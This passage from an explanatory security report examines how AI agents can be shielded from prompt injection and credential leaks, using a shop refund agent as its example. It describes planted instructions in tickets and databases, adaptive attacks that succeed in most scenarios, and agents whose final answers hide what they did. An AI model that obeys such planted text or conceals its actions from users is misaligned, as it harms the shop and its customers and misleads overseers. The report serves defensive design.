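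Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes themselves by giving five models 18 tasks. The prompt told them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, an approval or another condition changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without valid authority when nothing else enforced the rule.

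| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The numbers for Fable 5 are smaller because Anthropic's service refused some of the runs. Without a signal, the agent had no way to discover many of the changes, so those failures are weak evidence about the models. The status tool is a fairer test, and only GPT-5.6 Sol used it consistently. A service that checked authority at the moment of the change stopped every unauthorised action, but this result was guaranteed because the researcher scored the actions by the same rule. In separate timing tests, Santos-Grueiro's checking software added less than a millisecond on average to operations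 that took around 50 milliseconds.

The shop can't fully apply this method, because an outside company runs the payments service and doesn't know about the shop's tickets or approvals. The shop can still prevent the double refund by having the layer check for earlier refunds and record the new one as pending in a single step, before sending it. If the payments service reports a failure, the layer removes the record. If no answer arrives, the layer should keep the record until it has confirmed whether the money moved.

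An approval could still lapse while the request is on its way. For services with different owners, Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation that covers one exact action, works once and soon expires. The service makes the change and uses up the reservation in a single step. The payments service would have to support such reservations. Even then, if the supervisor changed her mind, the reservation would remain valid until it expired.

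## Filtering results and masking sensitive fields

The refund policy controls which calls go ahead, but not what they return. A call to `get_order` for order 4417 contains only an order number, and the shop has no reason to block it, but the result may include the customer's address and card number. A stricter check on the request wouldn't help, because an order number doesn't indicate what the database will return. The layer therefore has to filter each result before the model reads it.

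Results can also contain credentials that the agent never sent or asked for. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a case, found in an audit of agent logs, where a debugging command listed the programs running on a machine. One program's command line included a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and the key entered the context with the rest of the list. Command-line tools can also repeat the credential they have just used, as echo services do. Belt's *Credential-Blind Agentic Pentesting* describes a security tester's experiments with agents on practice machines, in which the agent supplied only a placeholder for a password but the login tool printed the real one.

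What a filter covers depends on where it sits. A mediating layer outside the agent masks the results of the tools behind it, so neither the model nor the code the agent launches can read the original values. But the output of a shell command on the agent's own machine may not pass through that layer. SlotGuard sits mainly between the agent's program and the model. It can mask everything the model reads, including shell output, but local code can still read the real values.

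### Four ways to mask an order record

Suppose `get_order` returns this record:

```
{
  "order_id": "4417",
  "status": "lost in transit",
  "total": 60,
  "name": "Maya Brandt",
  "email": "maya@example.com",
  "address": "12 Mill Lane, Salem",
  "card": "4111 1111 1111 1111",
  "courier_note": "No answer. Rang Maya on 555-0142."
}
```

To decide on the refund, the model needs only the order number, the status and the total. The layer can treat the other five fields in several ways:

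- **Drop** the field, so that neither its name nor its value reaches the model.
- **Redact** the value, which means keeping the field but overwriting all or part of its contents for good. Many products call this masking.
- **Replace** the value with a consistent reference such as `EMAIL_1`. The layer keeps a private table of references and real values, and uses the same reference whenever the value recurs.
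- **Allow** only the fields on a list, and drop everything else.

In the table's example, the shop's developer wrote the rules for dropping, redacting and replacing before the courier company started adding notes, so they cover only the name, email, address and card.

| Field | Drop | Redact | Replace | Allow only listed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `order_id` | 4417 | 4417 | 4417 | 4417 |
| `status` | lost in transit | lost in transit | lost in transit | lost in transit |
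| `total` | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| `name` | (gone) | [REDACTED] | PERSON_1 | (gone) |
| `email` | (gone) | [REDACTED] | EMAIL_1 | (gone) |
| `address` | (gone) | [REDACTED] | ADDRESS_1 | (gone) |
| `card` | (gone) | ends in 1111 | CARD_1 | (gone) |
| `courier_note` | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | (gone) |

Dropping a field reveals the least, but the result then doesn't show whether the shop has an email address for the customer. Redaction shows that a value exists, and leaving the last four digits of a card visible lets the agent tell the customer which card will get the refund. A reference lets the agent use a value without reading it. If the shop adds a tool for sending email, the model can address a message to `EMAIL_1`, and the layer fills in the real address when it runs the call. Matching references also show that two orders came from the same customer.

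Only the list of permitted fields stops the courier's note, which contains Maya's first name and phone number. The other methods let through any field nobody thought to cover. For the refund, the shop should allow the three fields the model needs and add a reference for the email address if the agent has to email the customer.

### Redpanda's field policies

Redpanda's *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies* describes a gateway feature, still in preview, that applies such rules to results from MCP servers. A policy specifies which tools and users it covers and whether the gateway keeps, masks or drops each field. Masking can replace a value with fixed text, hide part of it, rewrite it by pattern, or replace it with a hash, which is a scrambled string computed from the value.

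Equal values have equal hashes, so the model can match records without reading the values. But Redpanda doesn't yet support a salt, which is extra data the gateway would mix in before hashing. Without one, hashing protects short values poorly. A US social security number has nine digits, so an attacker can hash all one billion possibilities on an ordinary computer and see which one matches.

By default, the gateway passes every field that no rule covers. If the "Drop fields without policy" option is on, it passes only fields marked "keep".

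The difference matters when somebody changes the data. Suppose the shop renames `card` to `payment_card`. If the rule for `card` is strict, the gateway denies the call because the rule no longer matches anything. But rules that users create in Redpanda's web form are not strict by default, since some records may legitimately lack a field. The gateway would then pass the renamed field, including the card number. Redpanda writes that its policies "fail closed", meaning that the gateway denies a call when it can't enforce a rule, but this doesn't protect a renamed field under the form's default. With a list of permitted fields, the gateway would drop `payment_card` without anyone updating the list.

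Masking a value also doesn't stop an agent from searching for it. If the shop's agent could run general database queries, it could search for orders where the email is `maya@example.com`. The gateway would mask the email in the results, but any matching order would confirm that Maya is a customer. Redpanda advises withholding the query tool from anyone who must not learn which records exist.

### Detection by pattern

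Rules that apply to specific fields don't work on a customer's message, a web page or the output of a shell command, because these have no fields. Instead, the layer has to search the text for anything that looks sensitive.

*PII and secrets redaction*, documentation from the monitoring software company Grafana, gives a typical set of patterns. They match the known formats of keys from Amazon, GitHub, Stripe and others, assignments such as `PASSWORD=` followed by a value, and email addresses, but not names, postal addresses or phone numbers. These built-in patterns clean only the copy of the conversation that Grafana stores for monitoring, so the model can still read any keys in the original. A separate feature applies a company's own patterns to the text on its way to the model.

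Passwords are hard to detect because they have no fixed format. Belt tested a detector on output containing three secrets, one of which was the password `s3rvice`. The detector's patterns missed it because it looks like an ordinary word, and it was too short for the test for random-looking strings. Belt caught it by adding a rule for the program that printed it, which always puts the password after a hash and a colon. Once the detector had the value, it could find every later copy by exact comparison.

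Detection rates also depend heavily on the kind of data. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that combined patterns with a language-processing model on 500 invented documents. It found every email address and phone number, but missed 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisations' names. It also missed 79.8% of employee numbers at first, but none after the researchers added a pattern for that format. A company that knows its own formats can therefore improve a general detector with little effort by adding patterns for them.

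Even a very good detector lets something through if it has to process enough secrets. Suppose a detector catches 98% of secrets, and an agent's tool results contain 100 of them. If the misses are independent, the detector catches all 100 with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance that it misses at least one is:

```
1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87
```

On average it misses two. To get the 87% below 10%, the detector would have to catch about 99.9% of secrets.

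Real misses tend to cluster, so the 87% is only a rough guide. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) compared three scanners on ten types of credential, with 40 samples of each. Each scanner found either all the samples of a type or none. If misses were completely linked, a detector with a 98% catch rate would leak something only 2% of the time, but it would then leak all 100 secrets.

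Leaks can also affect more documents when the misses cluster in one kind of value. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, used patterns to search 100 invented résumés, each with nine personal values, and caught 800 of the 900. Every résumé leaked exactly one value, the name of the applicant's reference, whereas independent misses at the same rate would have caused leaks in about 65% of the résumés. The software already had the applicant's name and could search for it, but no pattern could recognise the reference's name. Adding a model that finds names raised the catch rate to 100% and took 13 to 38 milliseconds per résumé, compared with about nine seconds for a typical call to a language model. The résumés were short and uniform, with only five different reference names, so real documents would probably produce some misses.

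Small changes in the surrounding text can also make a pattern miss a credential. Mishra found that version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks, a popular scanner, missed six types of credential whenever a comma, closing bracket or ampersand came directly after them. It found a key in quotation marks but missed the same key in the middle of a web address. Grafana took its patterns from Gitleaks, but Mishra did not test whether Grafana's patterns have the same flaw.

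A 98% catch rate may be optimistic. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports that the best conventional scanner found 36.6% of 194 credentials exposed in web applications, while a newer tool, SecretSifter, found 77.8%. However, *SecretSifter* (2026), which describes a closely related test, acknowledges that the credentials came from a single organisation and that the tool's author had developed some of its rules knowing which types occurred there, so the tool's advantage might be smaller at other organisations.

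With a list of permitted fields, the layer doesn't have to recognise a secret to remove it. It drops the courier's note whether the note contains a phone number, a password or nothing sensitive. A secret can still get through if someone has typed it into a permitted field. The shop can make this less likely by also requiring `total` to be a number and `status` to be one of a few fixed phrases.

The list doesn't help with `read_ticket`, whose result is mainly the customer's message. The layer has to pass that message on for the agent to do its job, but doing so also passes on any password the customer has pasted in. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) points out that many privacy failures occur in free text such as notes and summaries, rather than in fields named after what they contain. The shop therefore needs both a list for order records and a detector for tickets.

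### References that the layer can resolve

Permanent redaction works only if no later step needs the value. Grafana gives the example of a refund that requires the customer's real social security number, and advises using a different layer in such cases, one that can restore the value.

*TRAP* (Moon, Nam et al., 2026) tested references on documents such as passports and payslips. The researchers replaced each private value with a label such as `[PRIVATE_buyer_ein]`, and the tool swapped in the real value when it ran. When the researchers told the software which values were private and where they were, models disclosed the requested value in at most 10% of cases and did their tasks about as well as before. Without references, Claude Sonnet 4.5 disclosed it in 93% of cases, with a basic prompt that didn't tell it to keep anything private. Both privacy and task accuracy fell when the software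 had to locate the values in an image of the document or decide which were private.

*Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares references with permanent redaction for agents that reuse records of earlier tasks. When agents wrote database queries about hospital patients, 45% to 59% of attempts under permanent redaction produced a query that ran, depending on the model. With references for only the sensitive parts of each field, 88% to 92% did. In a test on shopping searches, permanent redaction still leaked private values in 6% to 23% of trials, because the researchers masked the initial records but later tool results contained the values again. A layer therefore has to mask every tool result, including the results of calls it has already checked.

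Li and colleagues also tested replacing only the sensitive part of a field instead of the whole field. Correct answers to the hospital queries rose from 52% to 84% with one model and from 6% to 77% with another, because the model could still see how earlier queries were built. In the shopping test, however, partial replacement leaked sensitive data in 7% to 12% of trials, compared with under 1% when replacing whole fields. Partial replacement depended on a local model to find the sensitive words, and such a model can miss some.

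### SlotGuard

Xia and Park designed SlotGuard to hide private values from the company that runs the model. They assume that the company runs the model correctly but may keep whatever it receives. SlotGuard is for agents that work with files, web addresses and commands, where an ordinary placeholder can break the format the agent relies on.

For values that identify a person, a company or a machine, SlotGuard uses typed references that preserve the shape of the original. It changes a file path as follows:

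```
/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf
[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf
```

The model can still tell that this is a PDF in a folder called `legal`, but it can't read the names Alice and Acme or learn that the file is about laying off Bob. SlotGuard replaces passwords and keys with fake values in the same format, so a command that contains a key remains valid. Each real value keeps the same replacement throughout a session.

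SlotGuard uses fixed rules to find paths, email addresses, common key formats and similar values. An optional small model on the user's machine can propose other values, such as sensitive file names, and SlotGuard accepts a proposal only if the exact text occurs in the input. SlotGuard also records links between a value and its variants to catch a key that appears in pieces. When the model uses a file reference in a tool call, SlotGuard checks that the reference exists, has the right type and stays within the permitted folders. It then restores the real value on the user's machine.

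To measure leakage, Xia and Park generated 30 sessions with 9,229 file paths and another 200 sessions with 852 planted credentials. SlotGuard removed all 20,814 characters marked as sensitive in the first set, and no credentials leaked in the second. Without the links between variants, 200 of the 852 credentials (23.5%) leaked, which matches the number that the researchers had split into pieces.

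They then tested four models on 200 tasks, comparing SlotGuard with unmasked text, plain labels such as `API_KEY`, and typed placeholders modelled on another tool, VibeGuard. With plain labels, every model completed only 2.5% of the tasks. The table shows the completion rates for the other three.

| Model | SlotGuard | Typed placeholders | Unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 21.5% | 100% |
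| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 20.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.5% | 38.5% | 100% |

The typed placeholders could also be turned back into real values, so SlotGuard's advantage must come largely from keeping the format intact. The results were similar on 160 items that Xia and Park derived from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work. SlotGuard scored 87.5% to 95.0%, compared with 26.9% to 36.9% for typed placeholders. The items tested only whether the model picked the right file and came from just 40 file references. A small model lost more from masking on a 12-task test, falling from 100% without it to 83.3% with SlotGuard.

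Xia and Park generated the sessions and planted the secrets themselves, which makes the zero leakage less impressive. In a separate test on 30 new file names, the fixed rules found only 40% of the sensitive ones. The optional model raised this to 100% but typically took 742 milliseconds, whereas the rules process a whole turn in about 0.014 milliseconds. SlotGuard also failed to mask one of 24 difficult inputs, the path to an administrator's private login key. Xia and Park did not test whether an attacker could reconstruct values from the remaining text.

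### When the agent needs the real value

Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains why the company, which sells software for managing customer relationships, turned off masking for Agentforce, its agent product. Earlier AI features, such as drafting replies, still mask values that match a pattern or sit in fields marked as sensitive, then restore the originals in the model's response. Salesforce says masking slowed its agents down and interfered with their planning and actions, and that many customers had reported less accurate responses.

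Salesforce's example is an agent that needs details of an account to find similar ones. References wouldn't work here, because the model has to compare what the values mean, and a reference like `INDUSTRY_1` doesn't show which industries are alike.

The post gives no measurements or date, and the product may have changed since. But a company that advertises its protection of customer data had good reason to keep masking if it could, so its decision is credible evidence that the drawbacks of masking can outweigh the benefits. Salesforce relies instead on access controls, on agreements that stop outside model providers from keeping data, and on a plan to run Anthropic's Claude models inside its own network. The agreements and the private network reduce the number of copies of data outside the company, but they don't stop a tricked agent from putting a customer's details in an email, so the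 access controls have to limit what the agent can read.

Agyemang and colleagues tried to measure how much redaction worsens a model's answers. They had one model answer both the original and redacted prompts, and a judge model pick the better answer. The judge model chose the answer to the original prompt in 75% to 80% of cases. The models were very small and the largest comparison covered 50 prompts, so the result may not apply to current agents.

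Whether masking a field interferes with an agent's work depends on the task. An agent that decides on refunds doesn't need Maya's address, so the shop can hide it. If the shop wanted the agent to spot customers who often report missing parcels, it could use consistent references, because the agent would only need to recognise that several orders belong to one person. An agent that looks for misspelled addresses has to read them, unless the shop gives that job to an ordinary program and passes only the result to the agent.

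### What masking leaves behind

A text can still identify someone after their name is removed. Agyemang and colleagues tested redaction on 20 passages that identify a person or organisation by description, such as a company's finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. A judge model rated 95% of the passages as still identifying after redaction, the same share as before. When another model also rephrased the passages to remove identifying details, the share was 100%. The descriptions were the main content of these passages, so removing them would have left little to work with.

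Results that are harmless separately can also reveal something private when combined. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests agents on tasks in which a sensitive conclusion follows only from combining what different tools return. In the shop, one result might show that `PERSON_1` ordered a blood sugar meter and another that her parcels go to a particular workplace. A filter that examines one result at a time is unlikely to remove either fact. Consistent references make such combinations easier because they show which facts are about the same person. Belt notes that fresh references at every step would hide these connections but also make it harder for the agent to reason.

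The layer can resolve references in the wrong place, as it can with credential placeholders. If a planted instruction makes the shop's agent email `CARD_1` to an attacker, the layer might fill in Maya's card number. Each reference therefore needs a rule specifying the tools and arguments in which the layer may resolve it. For example, the layer might resolve `EMAIL_1` only in the recipient field of a message about Maya's order, and `CARD_1` only in calls to the payments service.

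Masking secrets also leaves planted instructions in place. A ticket with an instruction to refund ten other orders contains no key, card number or password, so a detector for sensitive values finds nothing to remove. The list of permitted fields removes instructions hidden in the courier's note because it drops the whole note, but it can't drop the customer's message, which the agent has to read.

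## What an agent can still do without a credential

The shop's agent no longer holds the payments key, so it can't read, copy or leak the key. But the mediating layer adds the key to every call its policy allows, so the agent can still do much of what the key permits. A planted instruction can therefore still make the agent send refunds.

The layer has to leave the agent the authority to act, or the agent couldn't do its job. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that their vault restricts which service a call can authenticate to, but not which call the model produces. An agent without any secret can therefore still carry out a destructive operation that its permissions cover.

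### Hardy's compiler

A confused deputy is a program that has been tricked into misusing its own authority. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

The compiler also recorded statistics in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to the files there. The same directory contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer named BILL as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

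Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. Banning writes to BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its customer and its own special permission, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Better password protection would not have helped, because nobody had stolen a password.

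In the shop, the payments key corresponds to the compiler's permission for SYSX, and the order number and amount to the file name. The agent and the layer together are the deputy, since the agent chooses the refund and the layer supplies the authority. The agent is easier to confuse than the compiler, because Tymshare's customer could choose only a file name, while the text of a ticket can influence which tools the agent calls and how often.

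### A false refund within the rules

Suppose order 4417 did arrive, but the customer wants her $60 back anyway. Her ticket contains a planted instruction saying staff have confirmed the loss and the agent must issue the refund at once. The agent follows it, and the call satisfies the whole refund policy because the order is hers and the amount is within the limits. The layer adds the key, and the payments service sends the money even though no secret has leaked.

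The shop could add a rule that the courier's record must show the parcel as lost. This would stop the false refund, but the customer could claim instead that the box arrived empty, which no record confirms or contradicts. When a refund depends on the customer's word, a fixed rule can check only the surrounding facts.

Hiding the key is useful even if an attacker can get the shop's money without it, because an attacker who can only trick the agent is in a much weaker position than a thief who has the key. But Kenney and colleagues still rate prompt injection as one of the largest threats even with their vault.

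| | Thief with a copy of the key | Attacker who can only trick the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Any computer, directly to the payments service | A ticket, then the agent and the layer |
| Actions | Everything the key permits | Refunds that satisfy the policy |
| Amount | Whatever the payments service allows | At most what the customer paid, and $100 per refund |
| Period | Until someone revokes the key | While the agent can issue refunds |
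| Record | Requests that look like the shop's own | The ticket, order and amount in the layer's log |

If the layer limits total refunds on an order to the amount paid, a dishonest customer can recover no more than she has spent, while a thief with the key might empty the shop's account. The shop can also stop false refunds by switching off the refund tool, without replacing a key that other systems use.

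These advantages depend on the rules being narrow. If an assistant may send any email to any address, the layer has almost nothing to enforce, and a planted instruction could make the assistant forward its owner's whole mailbox through the approved path. The objection is largely right for an agent like this, because hiding the mail password doesn't keep the mail private, though it still prevents the attacker from logging in and locking the owner out.

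### How often injections succeed

Published attack success rates for 2026 models range from zero to 99%, and much of the difference comes from how many attempts the attacker gets and whether they can learn from failures.

Many of the low figures come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, or from tests based on it. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging systems, and 35 goals for an attacker. Each attack is an instruction planted in a tool result. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that used one fixed wording against eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Between 0.0% and 43.4% of 949 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. A short policy in the prompt, telling the agent to treat tool results only as data, reduced the worst rate from 43.4% to 1.1%.

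Real attackers can change their wording when it fails. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating AI agents revise the planted text, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The goal was always a tool call unrelated to the user's task. The table compares results for the three models that appear in both tests.

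| Model | Fixed attack, share of attempts that succeeded | Adaptive attack, share of scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% |

The two columns measure different things. In the adaptive test, a single success in 320 attempts counted against a model. The tool calls in that test were also mostly harmless, so a model had less reason to be suspicious. Even so, a near-zero score against a fixed attack is poor evidence that a model will withstand a persistent attacker.

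Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in the adaptive test, but the attack still succeeded in 34% of scenarios, or 13% counting only the first 150 attempts. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, so the rate for Google's products may be lower. Argon itself wrote the attacks behind the 13% figure. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote them, none succeeded within 150 attempts. A model that seems safe today may therefore become easier to trick as attackers get better models.

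Human attackers also succeed regularly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It stayed roughly constant during the competition, so the participants did not run out of attacks that worked. They had an advantage over most real attackers, because they could read the preceding conversation and knew which tool call to aim for.

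Anthropic has published some of the lowest success rates for prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This is real progress, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would still be consistent with a true rate of about 2%, and 15 attempts are few compared with 320.

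Companies' own figures on prompt injection are also hard to compare. VentureBeat found that, for the models of spring 2026, Anthropic reported results for four kinds of agent, with repeated attempts for some of them, while OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks and Google published no score.

An attack can do damage even when the model doesn't do what the attacker wants. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 mostly small or older models, attacks compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. The shop's agent might refuse a false refund and then fail to answer the legitimate part of a ticket.

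### Acting for the requesting user

Since models can't reliably resist planted instructions, several remedies are meant to limit the authority they can misuse. One is to run each call with the authority of the person who requested it. Tymshare tried this after losing its billing records. A new system call let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, so an attempt to write to BILL with the customer's authority would fail. Hardy was dissatisfied with the result because some programs soon needed more than two authorities and the method didn't extend easily to permissions for things other than files.

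The method suits an assistant that works for one employee. If the layer uses her GitHub token, the agent can't open a repository she can't access, even if it follows a planted instruction. But it can still misuse her permissions, for instance by deleting a repository she controls.

This helps the shop less, because a customer has no authority to issue refunds. The layer has to use the shop's authority on her behalf, and it can at most restrict that authority to her own orders, as the refund policy already does.

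Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and grant permission to use it. When a ticket opens, the shop's layer could give the agent a reference that permits one refund of up to $60 on order 4417. The agent could not name another customer's order, even if a developer forgot to write a rule against it. The false refund would still go through, because the reference permits it.

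### Forwarding a user's token

The 2025 authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbid a server from forwarding the token it receives to another service. Suppose the agent's program sends an MCP server a token for that server, and the server needs data from a second service. Forwarding the same token would save the developer the trouble of getting another, but the server must get a separate token for the second service. A server must also accept only tokens issued for it.

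The rule lets each service check who is calling and whether the token was meant for it. If the second service accepted the forwarded token, it could mistake the server's request for one from the user's own program, and its log would record the wrong caller. A thief with a token for one service could also try it at others. With separate tokens, the second service can recognise the server and limit what the server may do.

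The protocol's security guidance uses "confused deputy" for a related flaw in login procedures. Some MCP servers connect many client programs to an outside service under a single client identifier. Once a user has approved that identifier, the service may store a cookie in her browser and skip the consent request next time. An attacker can register a program with the MCP server and send her a login link. When she opens it, the service recognises the identifier and the cookie, skips the consent request, and sends a login code to the attacker's address. He can exchange the code for access to her account. To prevent this, the MCP server must get her consent separately for each client program.

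This attack doesn't involve a language model and ends with stolen access, whereas the shop's agent gives away money without losing a credential. In both cases, a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who doesn't have that authority.

### Permissions for each task

The shop could also grant the agent only the permissions its current task needs. Most tickets are questions about where a parcel is or how to return a jacket, and the agent doesn't need the refund tool to answer them. If the layer withheld the tool from these sessions, an instruction planted in one of those tickets could not produce a refund.

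A person or a program then has to decide what each task requires. Kurakin and colleagues mention Conseca, a system in which a language model writes the policy for each purpose. This works only if the attacker can't influence that model. In the shop, the ticket itself is the main evidence of what the task requires. A model that read the ticket to choose the permissions could follow the same planted instruction as the agent.

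It would be safer to base the decision on the shop's records. For example, the layer could enable refunds only when the courier lists one of the customer's recent orders as lost or late. But tickets about empty boxes would still need the refund tool, so per-task permissions reduce the number of sessions open to attack without protecting the ones where customers have the most reason to lie.

### Human approval and its fatigue

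A person could approve each refund before the layer sends it. Kenney and colleagues recommend approval for transfers, deletions, permission changes and several other kinds of call. Refunds are transfers, so the recommendation would cover every refund the shop issues. If the shop issues 200 a day and a supervisor spends two minutes on each, the checks take over six and a half hours, and the agent saves little work.

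The supervisor would probably start approving refunds without reading them, as many users of Claude Code seem to do with its requests. This habit, called approval fatigue, is worse when nearly all requests are legitimate, because the supervisor may read carefully for weeks without finding a bad one.

The supervisor also needs accurate information. In most scenarios of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer concealed what it had done. They also argue that the full logs of an agent's actions are too long and complicated for users to inspect effectively. The shop's approval screen should show the courier's record for order 4417, which the layer can look up without the agent, because the agent's summary may wrongly report that the parcel is lost.

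Approval works better when requests are rare and the layer selects them by a fixed rule. The shop could send the supervisor only refunds above $100 and refunds for parcels the courier reports as delivered. She would then have perhaps ten decisions a day, including the false $60 refund. She can also use the layer's log to review a sample of the other refunds later. This won't recover the first false refund, but it may reveal a customer who repeatedly claims that parcels arrived empty.

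### CaMeL

Another remedy is to track where each piece of data came from. The best-known system that does this is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL builds on a design by Simon Willison, in which one model plans the work without reading untrusted text and another reads that text but has no access to tools. CaMeL adds labels that record the source of every value.

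For the shop's tickets, the planning model might write this program:

```
ticket = read_ticket(current_ticket)
number = quarantined_model("Which order is missing?", ticket)
order = get_order(number)
if order.status == "lost in transit":
    refund(order.order_id, order.total)
```

CaMeL then handles the ticket as follows:

1. The planning model reads the shop's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the program before anyone opens the ticket.
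2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls `read_ticket` and stores the message in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns an order number. It has no tools, so a planted instruction can't make it call one.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their labels, so `number` counts as untrusted.
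5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the arguments and their labels. The shop's policy could reject an order number from a ticket unless the order belongs to the ticket's author.

A planted instruction to refund ten orders fails because the program contains only one refund. The false refund on order 4417 also fails if the courier's record shows a delivery. The wording of the instruction makes no difference in either case, which is an advantage over a model that has learned to resist attacks.

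But if the shop also refunds empty boxes, the program has to use the quarantined model to check whether the customer reports one, and the customer can lie. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this limit of two-model designs. An injection can't add a call, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. A policy could refuse every refund that depends on the customer's word, but that would also block honest claims.

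*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original AgentDojo tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed about as many tasks as an ordinary agent.

### Later tests of CaMeL

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that CaMeL can reduce task completion considerably more. The paper tests CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, which an agent divides among four specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL fixes its plan before it has any data. If a result is unexpected, it can follow only the branches already in its program, whereas an ordinary agent can try something else. A fixed plan is enough for the shop's routine refunds, but might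 not be for investigating a strange complaint.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent. All three run CaMeL. The database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treat the instruction as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent includes it in its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model adds the email to its plan.

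The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instructions but not the data, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains a tool result. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% probably understates the weakness, since the benchmark's attacks weren't designed to exploit it. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

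The labels can also be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) develops a mathematical model of agents that track the sources of data. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the paper reports that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influences. Suppose the shop's program starts with `refund_due = True` and changes it to `False` unless the customer reports an empty box. If she does, the program skips the change and the value stays `True`. Her message decided the value, but the interpreter may still label it as trusted.

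Refusals can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who can see a refused call's arguments may learn private data from them. Showing only the refused tool's name is safe in the design the paper analyses. If the shop's layer blocks an email containing another customer's address, its notice should therefore leave out the text of the email.

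## Comparison with sandboxing and least privilege

No remedy for a tricked agent works every time, so it is important to limit the damage the agent can do. Sandboxing and least privilege are two older ways to do this, and a company that already uses both might wonder whether it also needs a mediating layer.

A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses code can reach. Least privilege limits what an identity, such as a user account or the holder of a key, may do. A mediating layer controls each request, including which credential it carries and which arguments it may contain. For the refund on order 4417, the sandbox determines whether the agent's machine can connect to the payments service, the key's permissions determine whether the agent can issue refunds at all, and the layer determines whether this $60 refund goes ahead.

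### Sandboxing

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) defines sandboxing for agents as restricting the environment in which each model or skill runs. The code gets a limited view of the files, limited network access, and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them.

Sandboxes differ in strength. A container gives code its own view of the files, processes and network, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape. gVisor, a sandboxing program from Google, handles most of the requests that the code would otherwise make to the kernel, so an attacker would have to break gVisor first. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but Anthropic points out that this isn't automatically safer, because the software that runs the virtual machine can have flaws too.

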